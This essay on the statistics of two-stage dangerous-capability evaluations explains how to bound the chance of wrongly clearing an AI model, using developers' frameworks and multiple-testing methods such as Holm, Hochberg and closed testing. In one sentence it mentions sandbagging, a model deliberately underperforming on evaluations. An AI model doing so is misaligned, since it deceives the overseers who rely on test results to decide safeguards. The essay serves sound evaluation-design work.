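# Controlling the chance of wrongly clearing an AI model in two-stage dangerous-capability evaluations

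## Staged capability evaluations and the risk of clearing a dangerous model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, or could cause it unaided. AI developers run these evaluations on their most advanced models, mostly before release, and use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of members' practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and autonomous AI research and development.

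The tests vary widely in the time and resources they need. In the quickest, a model answers a set of biology questions or attacks a practice computer system, and software marks the result. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that these automated tests often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do. In more demanding tests, specialists try at length to draw dangerous help out of the model, or researchers run an uplift study, in which some novices attempt a laboratory task with the model's assistance and others attempt it without. Studies that simulate a whole threat scenario come closest to the real danger, but they take so many resources that running one for every model may not be feasible. Developers therefore test in stages, with automated tests for every new model and expert tests where doubt remains.

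A model with a dangerous capability will not display it on every task, so it can pass a test by luck. Staging makes this more likely to happen at least once because it gives the model more chances to pass, and each additional capability tested increases the risk further. Medical statisticians have long worked on the same problem in clinical trials, where researchers also measure several outcomes and sometimes revise their plans midway.

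### The developers' two tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) has the most explicit two-tier design. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It defines a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each area in words. For example, a model is High in the biological and chemical area if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools could offer, in creating known biological or chemical threats.

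No automated test measures that directly, so OpenAI runs Scalable Evaluations, which are automated tests of proxies for the threshold. Each has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. The second tier, Deep Dives, gathers further evidence to check the results of the Scalable Evaluations. Deep Dives can include attempts by human experts to elicit dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), biological laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations.

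Every model that falls under the framework goes through the Scalable Evaluations. The results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company, which may find that the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a Deep Dive if it needs more evidence. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may also conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action, so the first stage alone can clear a model. The group decides whether to order a Deep Dive, whatever the scores. OpenAI says it relies so heavily on automated tests because it releases models more often than it used to and wants evaluations that can keep up, with periodic deeper studies to validate them.

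OpenAI reaches these verdicts one capability at a time. On the first launch under version 2, it placed two models, o3 and o4-mini, below High in all three categories, making six separate clearances. More recent models have been cleared in some categories but not others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's November 2026 findings that GPT-6.2 Sol had reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology but was below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI had also rated an August 2026 release of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity and biology but below High in self-improvement. The company had already said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it still used the framework's categories in November.

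Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a different test in its first stage. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in a version that predates the company's change of approach in 2026, required a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met this bar if its gain on automated tests in risky domains was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in training compute, or if six months' worth of new fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing out capabilities had accumulated. A designated official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could also order a comprehensive assessment at will. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

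The comprehensive assessment required much more. Anthropic's staff had to map the likely routes to harm and produce strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. They also had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not get useful results from it, and to forecast how far later improvements might raise its scores. If they could not make this case, Anthropic would act as though the model had passed the threshold. The company expected that it might do this for long periods with models that had not been shown to be close to the threshold.

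Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which uses "early warning evaluations", defines Critical Capability Levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets an "alert threshold" below each level to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google conducts a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. For later versions, it first checks for a material gain in capability, and it may run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations to confirm that the model is still below the critical level.

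When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level, with internal and outside experts as needed. If the company judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from that level, its response may include updating the alert threshold. Updating it may be sensible engineering, since a warning that comes too early is of little use. But an evaluator can calculate the chance of a wrong verdict only if the rule stays fixed while the results come in.

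All three companies sometimes apply a verdict on one model to related models. Anthropic's preliminary assessment did this most openly. It measured how much a new model differed from an earlier one, so any mistake about the earlier model carried over to its successors until the next comprehensive assessment. OpenAI does not ordinarily require extra safety measures for a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below High, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

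The companies' procedures do not quantify the chance that a dangerous model gets through. OpenAI comes nearest with its aim of "high recall", which means catching a large share of the models that have the capability, but it does not say how large. The companies do make clear that they consider missing a harmful capability worse than running an unnecessary test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may therefore deliberately send too many models for further assessment.

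### Clearing a model as a hypothesis test

To calculate the chance of that mistake, an evaluator needs a simpler setup than the companies' verbal thresholds describe. Suppose there is a large pool of tasks for one capability. The evaluator draws some at random, lets the model attempt each one once, and counts the successes. The model's success rate is the share of the whole pool on which such attempts would succeed. The danger threshold, p0, is the success rate at or above which the model counts as having the capability. The illustrations here use a threshold of 5%.

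A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps until the data make it hard to believe. For capability i the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous:

H_i: success rate on capability i ≥ p0.

Clearing the model for that capability means rejecting H_i and concluding that the model's success rate is below p0. False clearance means rejecting H_i when it is true. This is a type I error, which standard hypothesis tests are designed to limit.

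The choice of null hypothesis determines whether an evaluator must show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model is safe. An evaluator who runs ten tasks and sees no successes has no evidence against that hypothesis and would clear the model, yet a model that succeeds on exactly 5% of tasks fails all ten about 60% of the time. If the null hypothesis is instead that the model is dangerous, a ten-task test is too small to clear any model. Anthropic's rule also presumes danger, since it counts a model as over the threshold unless staff can show otherwise. OpenAI has done the same in particular cases. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that addresses the company's legal obligations, reports that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, as it did in August 2026 with the cyber capabilities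 of its Astra model.

The same OpenAI document explains that some evaluations can help rule out a capability, but a high score on them does not establish that the model has it. Failure to reject H_i is similarly inconclusive, because the model may be dangerous, or it may be harmless and the test too small to show it.

The strength of the evidence against H_i is usually expressed as a p-value. Here it is the largest probability, if the model were dangerous, of a result at least as reassuring as the one seen. The word "largest" is there because "dangerous" covers every success rate from 5% upwards. A model at 5% is more likely to produce a clean result than a model at 10%, so the calculation uses 5%. For x successes in n independent tasks, the p-value is the probability of x or fewer successes at that rate:

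p-value = Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · p0^k · (1 − p0)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n. When there are no successes at all, the sum shrinks to (1 − p0)^n.

Before the test, the evaluator sets an error allowance, alpha, the largest probability of false clearance they will accept. They clear the model if the p-value is at most alpha. With alpha at 0.05 and p0 at 5%, a model with no successes in n tasks is cleared if 0.95^n is at most 0.05. This value is 0.0510 at 58 tasks, which is too high, and 0.0485 at 59. The evaluator therefore needs at least 59 tasks to clear a capability when the model has no successes. With one success, the minimum is 93 tasks.

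This is a much stricter rule than checking whether the model scored below the threshold. Two successes in 60 tasks is an observed rate of 3.3%, which is under 5%. But a model whose true rate is exactly 5% scores two or fewer about 42% of the time, so an evaluator who used the danger threshold itself as the pass mark would clear such a model that often. OpenAI's indicative thresholds and Google's alert thresholds could provide a margin for chance if the companies set them low enough for the number of tasks.

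A stricter test has less power, which is the probability of clearing a model that really is below the threshold. Take a model with a true success rate of 1%, a fifth of the danger threshold. The chance that it fails all 60 tasks, and so is cleared, is only 55%. If it has a 1% success rate on each of three capabilities, and the tests are independent, the chance of clearing it on all three is 16%. When such a model is not cleared, the developer faces delay, expensive safeguards or another round of testing that the model did not need.

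These calculations, including the 5% error allowance, account only for sampling error and assume that the tasks and methods represent the threat fairly. If a model could succeed on 5% of tasks in skilled hands but the evaluator's prompts and tools bring out only half of that, the chance of seeing no successes on 60 tasks rises from under 5% to 22%, and the p-value does not reflect the change. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem by treating any one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may later get from it. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

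### How the error grows

An evaluator who tests a model for three capabilities makes three separate decisions, and each could be a false clearance. Suppose the model sits exactly at the danger threshold on all three, the tests are independent, and each has a 5% chance of false clearance. The evaluator avoids a false clearance on a given test with probability 0.95, and on all three with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857. The chance of at least one false clearance is therefore about 14.3%.

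Retesting also raises the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. Suppose an evaluator tests for one capability and, if the first test does not clear the model, runs a second with new tasks and a new 5% allowance for error. The chance that a dangerous model is cleared on one of the two tests is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%. With three capabilities and a possible retest for each, the chance of at least one false clearance rises to 26.5%, even though each test has only a 5% allowance, because the evaluator avoids error only if all six possible tests give the right result.

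The second stage's effect on the risk of false clearance depends on how the evaluator uses it. If a Deep Dive only double-checks a good result, a model must pass both tests to be cleared, and the chance of false clearance for one capability falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But a dangerous model gets a second chance to be cleared if the Deep Dive can overturn a bad result. OpenAI describes Deep Dives as a source of additional evidence about what the Scalable Evaluations found and leaves the final determination to holistic judgment, so reviewers could use them either way.

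The error also grows when the evaluator keeps the old data and adds to it. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who start with a subset of a benchmark and go on to the full set if the early results come close to an area of concern. Suppose an evaluator runs 59 tasks and clears the model if it succeeds at none. If it succeeds at exactly one, the evaluator runs 34 more and clears the model if it fails them all, on the grounds that one success in 93 tasks is acceptable. Either rule, no successes in 59 tasks or at most one in 93, would keep the error within the 5% limit if the evaluator had committed to it from the start. Used one after the other, they clear a model at the danger threshold 7.5% of the time.

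The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false clearance among all the capabilities tested. It depends on which capabilities the model really has, which the evaluator does not know. If only one of the three is at or above the threshold, only one false clearance is possible. A procedure controls the FWER in the strong sense if the rate stays at or below alpha no matter which capabilities, or how many, are dangerous.

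A weaker guarantee, which covers only the case where all the capabilities are dangerous, can be badly misleading. Suppose an evaluator runs 60 tasks each for biology, cyber and autonomy, pools the 180 results, and clears all three capabilities if there are three successes or fewer. A model with a success rate of exactly 5% in every area would be cleared only 1.9% of the time, well inside the allowance. But if the model has a 5% success rate in biology and no ability in the other two areas, the 120 cyber and autonomy attempts add no successes to the total, and the evaluator wrongly clears the model for biology 65% of the time. Strong control is the more useful guarantee because developers do meet models with uneven profiles, as OpenAI's verdicts on GPT-6.2 Sol illustrate.

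The figures of 14.3% and 26.5% are for a model exactly at the threshold, and the risk drops quickly above it. A model with a 10% success rate fails all 60 tasks about once in 550 attempts. Even with three capabilities and two chances at each, its overall chance of a false clearance is only about 1%. The risk is therefore concentrated in borderline cases, but developers meet these routinely, because capabilities tend to rise from one model to the next and eventually come close to a threshold. Borderline cases are also the most likely to leave enough doubt for a second stage.

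Treating the tests as independent is also a simplification, because the same model attempts all the tasks and a weakness in the evaluator's method could lower its scores in several areas at once. Dependence between the tests can raise or lower the overall chance of error. Whatever the dependence, that chance cannot exceed the sum of the individual tests' error chances, which is 15% for three tests at 5% each and 30% for six.

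Banning second chances would stop part of this growth, but it would also make harmless models much less likely to be cleared. For the model with a 1% success rate, a second set of 60 tasks raises the chance of clearance on one capability from 55% to 79%, and the chance of clearing all three from 16% to 50%. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to want a second test. To allow one while keeping the total error within a limit, statisticians have developed closed testing, for several hypotheses at once, and combination tests, for data that arrive in stages.

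### A running example

An invented case lets us compare such methods on the same numbers. A developer tests a new model for three capabilities, called biology, cyber and autonomy for short. The danger threshold for each is 5%. In the first stage, the model attempts 60 automated tasks per capability and succeeds once, on a cyber task.

| Capability | Tasks | Successes | Observed rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
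| Biology | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0.046 |
| Cyber | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 0.192 |
| Autonomy | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0.046 |

The formula above gives a p-value of 0.95^60 = 0.046 for biology and for autonomy. For cyber, the evaluator adds the probability of exactly one success, 60 × 0.05 × 0.95^59 = 0.145, for a total of 0.192. The same evidence can be expressed as a confidence limit. With no successes in 60 tasks, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 4.9%, just under the danger threshold. With one success, it is 7.7%.

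If the evaluator judges each capability separately at an alpha of 0.05, the model is cleared for biology and autonomy but not for cyber, although its observed cyber rate is only a third of the danger threshold. Cyber is the obvious candidate for a second stage. The other two clearances are narrow. If the evaluator lowered alpha to even 0.045 for each of them to account for the other tests, both would have to be withdrawn.

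## Closed testing and divided error allowances for several capabilities

Whether the evaluator in the running example should keep the biology and autonomy clearances depends on what a clearance leads to. According to the Frontier Model Forum, capability assessments test whether a model has any of the capabilities a developer listed in advance, and the results inform what the developer does next. A developer that clears a model for biology might release it without the filters that block questions about pathogens, or cancel a laboratory study it would otherwise have funded. A correct verdict on cyber would not make up for a wrong clearance on biology. The familywise error rate is therefore the risk that the developer drops at least one protection it needed. A wrong clearance may also last, since developers cannot run evaluations constantly, as Google DeepMind points out in *An Approach to Technical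 AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

Drug regulators have the same worry, which the US FDA addresses in its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). Eglovitch (2022), in *FDA finalizes multiple endpoints guidance*, quotes the agency's concern that false conclusions become more likely as a trial measures more outcomes, unless the analysis allows for their number. Danzer, Rufibach and colleagues (2025), in *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs*, discuss cancer trials that succeed if the drug improves either overall survival or survival without disease progression, which gives the drug two chances to succeed by luck.

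Limiting only the expected share of clearances that are false is a looser standard, because it permits more errors as the number of clearances grows. A developer could therefore make room for a mistake in biology by adding several capabilities that the model plainly lacks. Holm (1979) explains in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* that researchers need strong control, the stricter standard, if they want to claim each rejected hypothesis safely. There is a serious argument that no correction is needed when a developer releases a model only after clearing every capability, but it does not apply where each clearance takes effect by itself.

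The chance of at least one false rejection grows with the number of tests. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) puts it at about 40% for ten independent tests at 5% each. A developer that divided biology, cyber and autonomy into ten narrower capabilities, and didn't correct for the number of tests, would run that risk of wrongly clearing a model on at least one capability if the model were at the threshold on all ten.

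### The closure principle

In 1976 Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel published closed testing, a general method of controlling the familywise error rate. For every possible group of capabilities, the evaluator tests the intersection hypothesis that the model is dangerous in every capability in the group. Each test uses the full error allowance, alpha, and the evaluator clears a capability only after rejecting every hypothesis that includes it.

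Three capabilities can form seven groups of one, two or three. The table lists each group with its smallest first-stage p-value and the results of the Bonferroni and Simes tests, explained on the following pages.

| The model is dangerous in | Smallest p-value | Bonferroni limit | Rejected by Bonferroni's test? | Rejected by Simes's test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, cyber and autonomy | 0.046 | 0.0167 | No | No |
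| Biology and cyber | 0.046 | 0.025 | No | No |
| Biology and autonomy | 0.046 | 0.025 | No | Yes |
| Cyber and autonomy | 0.046 | 0.025 | No | No |
| Biology | 0.046 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber | 0.192 | 0.05 | No | No |
| Autonomy | 0.046 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |

To clear biology, the evaluator must reject four of the seven hypotheses: the ones for biology alone, for each of the two pairs that include it, and for all three capabilities together.

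The proof that this gives strong control is short. Let T be the set of capabilities in which the model really is dangerous. If T is empty, a false clearance is impossible. If it is not, the hypothesis H_T, that the model is dangerous in everything in T, is true. Suppose the evaluator wrongly clears some capability. That capability belongs to T, so H_T was among the hypotheses the evaluator had to reject in order to clear it. Therefore

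P(at least one false clearance) ≤ P(the evaluator rejects H_T) ≤ alpha.

The evaluator does not need to know which group T is, because the list includes a test of every group. Each of the seven tests can use the full 5% because wrongly rejecting another hypothesis leads to a wrong clearance only if the evaluator also rejects H_T, which happens at most 5% of the time. The proof requires each test to keep to its own limit, but it makes no assumption about how results on different capabilities depend on one another.

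Closed testing also lets an evaluator use a pooled test safely. Pooling the 180 tasks gives a valid test of the hypothesis that the model is dangerous in all three areas, but not of the hypothesis that it is dangerous in biology. To clear the model in biology, the evaluator must also reject the two pairwise hypotheses that include biology and then the hypothesis about biology alone. A model at the threshold in biology passes that last test less than 5% of the time.

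The principle does not specify how to test each group. *Seamless phase II/III clinical trials using early outcomes* (Friede, Stallard and Parsons, 2019) lists several options for medical trials, including Bonferroni's and Simes's tests and others that use the known correlation between treatments compared with a single control group. The choice of test determines how much evidence is needed to clear a harmless model.

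### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides alpha equally among the capabilities. With three capabilities and an alpha of 0.05, the evaluator clears a capability only if its p-value is at most 0.0167. The three chances of error then add up to 5%, so the familywise error rate is at most 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on each other.

To clear a model that has no successes, the evaluator now needs 80 tasks per capability, because 0.95^80 is 0.0165, just below the new limit, while 0.95^79 is 0.0174, just above it. Without the correction, 59 tasks were enough. The total for all three capabilities rises from 177 tasks to 240. In the running example, biology and autonomy each have a p-value of 0.046, nearly three times the new limit, so the evaluator must withdraw both clearances.

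The shares need not be equal. In a weighted Bonferroni test, the evaluator fixes them in advance so that they add up to alpha, for example 0.03 for biology and 0.01 each for cyber and autonomy. Biology then needs 69 clean tasks, and cyber and autonomy need 90 each. A developer might give biology the larger share if its tasks cost far more to run.

As a closed test, the ordinary Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. It rejects a group's hypothesis when the smallest p-value in the group is at most alpha/3, even if the group has only one or two capabilities. The chance of error is then at most two thirds of alpha for a pair and one third of alpha for a single capability. Holm's procedure allows each group the full alpha by comparing the smallest p-value in a group of m capabilities with alpha/m. This gives the limits in the table, which are 0.0167 for all three capabilities, 0.025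 for a pair and 0.05 for one.

The evaluator can apply Holm's procedure without going through all seven hypotheses. Put the p-values in order from smallest to largest:

1. If the smallest is at most alpha/3, clear that capability. Every group that includes it has at most three members and so a limit of at least alpha/3, which means that the evaluator can reject them all.
2. The remaining groups that include the second capability are the pair it forms with the third, and the second by itself. The pair has the stricter limit, so clear the second capability if its p-value is at most alpha/2.
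3. For the third capability, only the hypothesis about it alone remains. Clear it if its p-value is at most alpha.

The evaluator stops at the first failure. In the running example, the first comparison fails because 0.046 is above 0.0167, so the evaluator clears nothing under Holm's procedure either.

An evaluator using Holm's procedure, however, could clear all three capabilities with clean results on 80, 72 and 59 tasks, for a total of 211 instead of 240. Holm argued that the procedure should always replace Bonferroni's, because it never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni's and usually has a better chance of rejecting false ones. In an example with ten independent tests, four hypotheses were true, four were plainly false and two were moderately false. Holm's procedure rejected both moderately false hypotheses with probability 0.565, compared with 0.439 for Bonferroni's.

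Holm's procedure, like Bonferroni's, needs only valid p-values. Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Multistage tests of multiple hypotheses*, consider this its main advantage where correlations are hard to model. They simulated a trial with three outcomes 50,000 times for each of several combinations of true effects. When the treatment had no effect on any outcome, Holm's procedure wrongly found an effect on the first outcome in 1.7% of runs. This rate rose to 4.3% when the treatment clearly worked on the other two outcomes but still had no effect on the first. The procedure had moved the unused error allowance to the first outcome, the only one where a false finding was still possible, and the familywise error rate stayed below 5%.

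If the tests are known to be independent, the evaluator can relax the limits slightly. Holm gives the formula 1 − (1 − alpha)^(1/m), which is 0.01695 for three capabilities. This increase is too small to reduce the 80 clean tasks the model needs here.

### Simes and Hochberg

Both procedures use only the smallest p-value in a group and ignore the information in the others. If a model is dangerous in all three areas, three fairly good results at once are much less likely than one. In 1986 R. J. Simes proposed a test that takes this into account. For a group of three, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis if any one of these conditions holds: the smallest p-value is at most alpha/3, the second smallest is at most 2 × alpha/3, or the largest is at most alpha.

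Simes proved that the test has an error rate of exactly alpha when the p-values are independent. Some kinds of dependence can raise the rate above alpha, so the gain requires an assumption about dependence that Holm's procedure does not need.

Simes's test applies only to a whole group of hypotheses. For exploratory work, Simes suggested extending it to single hypotheses by finding the largest p-value that meets its limit, then rejecting that hypothesis and every one with a smaller p-value, but this can make false rejections likely. *A Stagewise Rejective Multiple Test Procedure Based on a Modified Bonferroni Test* (Hommel, 1988) considers 100 independent tests in which half the hypotheses are true and the other half are false and almost always rejected. Simes's suggested method then has a 72.5% chance of at least one false rejection. Hommel instead applied Simes's test to every group and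 followed the closure principle. In a worked example with ten p-values, nine of them below 0.05, Holm's procedure rejected one hypothesis and Hommel's rejected three.

Hochberg (1988), in *A Sharper Bonferroni Procedure for Multiple Tests of Significance*, derived a simpler rule from the same closed test. It uses Holm's limits but starts with the largest p-value. If that p-value is at most alpha, the evaluator clears every capability. If not, the evaluator leaves that capability uncleared and compares the next largest p-value with alpha/2. If this one meets the limit, the evaluator clears its capability and any with a smaller p-value. Otherwise, the evaluator compares the last p-value with alpha/3. The rule is slightly weaker than Hommel's, and on Hommel's ten p-values it rejects only one hypothesis, as Holm's does.

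In the running example, the model's success on one cyber task stops Hochberg's rule from clearing it on any capability. The largest p-value is 0.192, which is above the limit of 0.05, and the other two are both 0.046, which is above their limits of 0.025 and 0.0167. If the model had failed that task too, all three p-values would have been 0.046, and Hochberg's rule would have cleared it on all three capabilities, while Holm's would still have cleared it on none. With the one success, the evaluator can reject the hypothesis that the model is dangerous in both biology and autonomy, as the table shows, but cannot reject the hypothesis that it is dangerous in all three, which is required for any clearance. The poor cyber result prevents clearance on biology because the evaluator uses it as evidence about the three capabilities as a group.

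### Fixed orders and graphs

An evaluator who ranks the capabilities in advance does not need to divide alpha. In fixed-order testing, the evaluator tests the first capability at the full 5%. If the model passes, the evaluator tests the second at 5%, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Any false rejection requires rejecting the first true hypothesis in the order, which has a probability of at most alpha. *StatClaim* (2026) includes a version of this argument checked in the proof language Lean. Fixed-order testing is a closed test in which the evaluator judges each group only by its highest-ranked member.

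In the running example, the developer does better if the evaluator tests biology first, then autonomy, then cyber. Biology and autonomy pass at 0.046, and testing stops at cyber. The evaluator clears only biology if the order is biology, then cyber, then autonomy, and clears nothing if cyber comes first.

The evaluator must therefore choose the order before seeing the results. Ranking the capabilities by their p-values afterwards would be equivalent to testing each at 5% with no correction, and the error rate for a model at the threshold would rise back to 14.3%. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) requires the order in its own fixed-order test to come from data independent of the sample being tested. An evaluator could use an earlier model's scores and start with the capability on which that model scored lowest.

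A fixed order is risky when a model is much stronger in one area than in others, as GPT-6.2 Sol was. An evaluator who tested biology first would have had to stop there, and could not have cleared the model for self-improvement, however weak it was in that area.

Testing every combination of hypotheses soon becomes unmanageable, since ten capabilities make 1,023 combinations. *A graphical approach to sequentially rejective multiple test procedures* (Bretz and colleagues, 2009) replaces this full list of intersection tests with a graph. The evaluator draws one node for each hypothesis, gives each node a share of alpha, and adds weighted arrows to show where that share goes if the hypothesis is rejected. Holm's procedure is the graph in which every node starts with an equal share and divides it equally among the others. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012)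 proves that stepwise rules of this kind control the familywise error if each step controls the error when all the remaining hypotheses are true, and if a rejection never makes the limits for the others stricter.

Suppose the weighted split allows an error of 0.03 for biology and 0.01 each for cyber and autonomy. After clearing biology, the evaluator divides its 0.03 equally between the other two, so each has 0.025. After clearing either of these, the evaluator adds its 0.025 to the last capability's allowance, which becomes the full 0.05. If cyber is cleared before autonomy, a model with no successes needs 69 tasks in biology, 72 in cyber and 59 in autonomy, 200 in all. The same split would take 249 tasks if the evaluator didn't reallocate the allowances.

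This graph would not clear the model on any capability in the running example, because biology's 0.046 is above its limit of 0.03. A more lopsided graph could have given biology 0.048 and the others 0.001 each, with biology's share going first to autonomy. The model would then have passed on biology and then on autonomy, whose limit would have risen to 0.049. This is close to testing in a fixed order, and the 0.001 reserved for autonomy is of little use, since autonomy would have needed 135 clean tasks if biology had failed.

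Danzer and colleagues use a graph like this for their two survival outcomes, and also estimate the correlation between the tests. Their approach recovered about two thirds of the power for overall survival that a simple Bonferroni correction loses. Evaluators of AI models rarely have a comparable estimate of the correlation.

### What the correction costs

The running example's 60 tasks are too few to show the differences well, because Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures cannot clear anything with them. The table therefore assumes that the evaluator runs 124 independent tasks for each capability, the smallest number at which a single 5% test allows two successes. The p-value is 0.0495 with two successes and 0.013 with one. The table gives the probabilities for three models. The first has a true success rate of 1% on all three capabilities. The second has the same rate in biology and autonomy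 but is plainly dangerous in cyber. The third is exactly at the 5% threshold on all three.

| Procedure | First model: cleared on all three | Second model: cleared for biology | Third model: at least one false clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66% | 87% | 14.1% |
| Bonferroni | 27% | 65% | 3.9% |
| Holm | 55% | 65% | 3.9% |
| Hochberg | 66% | 65% | 3.9% |
| Fixed order, biology first | 66% | 87% | 5.0% |
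| Fixed order, cyber first | 66% | 0% | 5.0% |

If a model is harmless in every area, most of the power lost to Bonferroni can be recovered. Hochberg's rule clears it on everything as often as uncorrected testing does, and Holm's comes fairly close without any assumption about dependence between the tests. The second model gets no such benefit, because it fails in cyber and so cyber's error allowance is not passed on to biology. Only testing the capabilities in a well-chosen order helps in that case, and the evaluator has to guess the order beforehand.

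*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments that decide whether to ship a change. When the correction covered only the measures that counted towards success, 23.1% of changes shipped under Bonferroni's procedure and about 4.5 percentage points more under Holm's and Hommel's. When it covered all the measures, the difference between Holm and Bonferroni nearly vanished. An evaluator could likewise exclude from the correction any test that doesn't affect clearance, such as one run only for research.

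The same paper defends Bonferroni because it provides valid confidence intervals for every measure. Holm acknowledged in 1979 that his stepwise procedure rejects more hypotheses but cannot produce narrower confidence sets. This matters if a developer wants to publish how capable a model might be as well as whether it passed. In the running example, Bonferroni gives upper limits on the success rate of 6.6% for biology and autonomy and 9.7% for cyber, with 95% confidence that all three hold at once. When each capability is judged separately, the limits are 4.9% for biology and autonomy and 7.7% for cyber.

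### Published claims that a capability is absent

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI evaluations. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something, but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot do it at a rate that matters for policy. They treat the second claim as a one-sided test against a threshold p0, with the same setup as the running example. They derive exact tests and power curves for one capability, a sequential version that can stop early, and Bonferroni and Simes corrections for several capabilities.

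Applying these tools to published data, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may still have been harmless. The finding also depends on how a policy claim is translated into a success rate, because lower thresholds require many more tasks. Ruling out a 1% success rate for one capability takes 299 tasks with no successes, compared with 59 for a 5% rate, and a Bonferroni correction for three capabilities raises the 299 to 408. An evaluator who sees no successes in 20 tasks can rule out only rates of about 14% and above.

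Choosing the rate is hard because the thresholds developers state in words can be fairly abstract, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges, and evaluators have to rely on proxies. For instance, they can test whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen, since they cannot watch an amateur build a bioweapon with its help. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) thinks evaluation results are a good argument that a system is safe when its capabilities are low enough, but that confidence in the argument should fall as the results approach a threshold.

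Some developers' reports do not give enough information for any statistical test. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examines OpenAI's report on o3, which OpenAI placed below High in every category. OpenAI described one of its four biology tests as close to saturation, meaning o3 scored near the maximum, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 had not crossed the threshold, and did not say what results would have changed that conclusion. Without a pass mark, an outsider cannot calculate a p-value for the conclusion or adjust it to account for the other categories.

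## Adding a second stage and changing its size

In the running example, Holm's procedure does not clear the model in any area, although the model succeeded on only one of 180 tasks. The developer will want to run more tasks, and the sensible number depends on the results so far, because the model came close to being cleared in biology and autonomy but not in cyber. Medical statisticians call choosing the number this way sample-size re-estimation. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Statistics and Uncertainty Adjustments in Efficient Adaptive Design* (Bartroff and Lai, 2011) describes a trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks in bypass patients. Halfway through, the drug had achieved only half the expected reduction, and the researchers proposed enlarging the trial.

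### Why the ordinary pooled test fails

An evaluator who fixes the total number of tasks in advance can run them in two batches and pool the results. A 93-task cyber test that allows one success clears a model at the danger threshold 5.0% of the time, whether or not the evaluator looks at the results after 60 tasks.

The chance of wrongly clearing a model rises when the evaluator chooses the total number of tasks after seeing early results. The earlier example, which extended a 59-task test to 93 tasks after one success, had an error of 7.5%, and allowing further extensions increases it. Suppose the evaluator runs 60 tasks and then adds just enough for the model to pass if it fails all the new ones. With no successes, they stop at 60 and clear the model. With one success they add 33 tasks, with two they add 64, with three they add 93, and with four or more they stop without clearing it. This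 rule clears a model at the threshold 8.3% of the time.

The error grows because the evaluator chooses, for each first-stage result, a second-stage size that gives that result a lot of weight. If outcomes are normally distributed, always choosing the size most favourable to clearance would raise the error of a 5% test to about 11.5%.

### Splitting the error allowance between stages

The simplest remedy is to give each stage its own share of alpha, for example 0.025. The chances of error then add up to at most 0.05, as in Bonferroni's correction. If the second test uses only new tasks, the evaluator can choose their number after seeing the first results, but must fix the total beforehand if the test pools old and new tasks.

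Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve*, applied a split like this to AI benchmarks, though not for dangerous capabilities. The experiment tested whether a small language model solves competition mathematics problems better after reading four candidate solutions or from scratch. On the first 30-problem benchmark, comparing the two approaches in cases where all four candidates were wrong gave a p-value of 0.109. Farmanfarmaian then added a second 30-problem benchmark, having decided beforehand to do so if this value fell between 0.05 and 0.15.

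That rule created a second chance to find an effect, which the original analysis did not account for. Farmanfarmaian devised a correction after collecting the data. It reserved a significance level of 0.025 for a finding from the first benchmark alone and applied Holm's procedure at 0.025 to three comparisons on the pooled data. The adjusted p-values were 0.0133 where at least two candidates were right, 0.0236 where all were wrong and 0.0755 where exactly one was right. The first two were significant. Reading the candidates had helped the model when at least two were right and hurt it when all were wrong.

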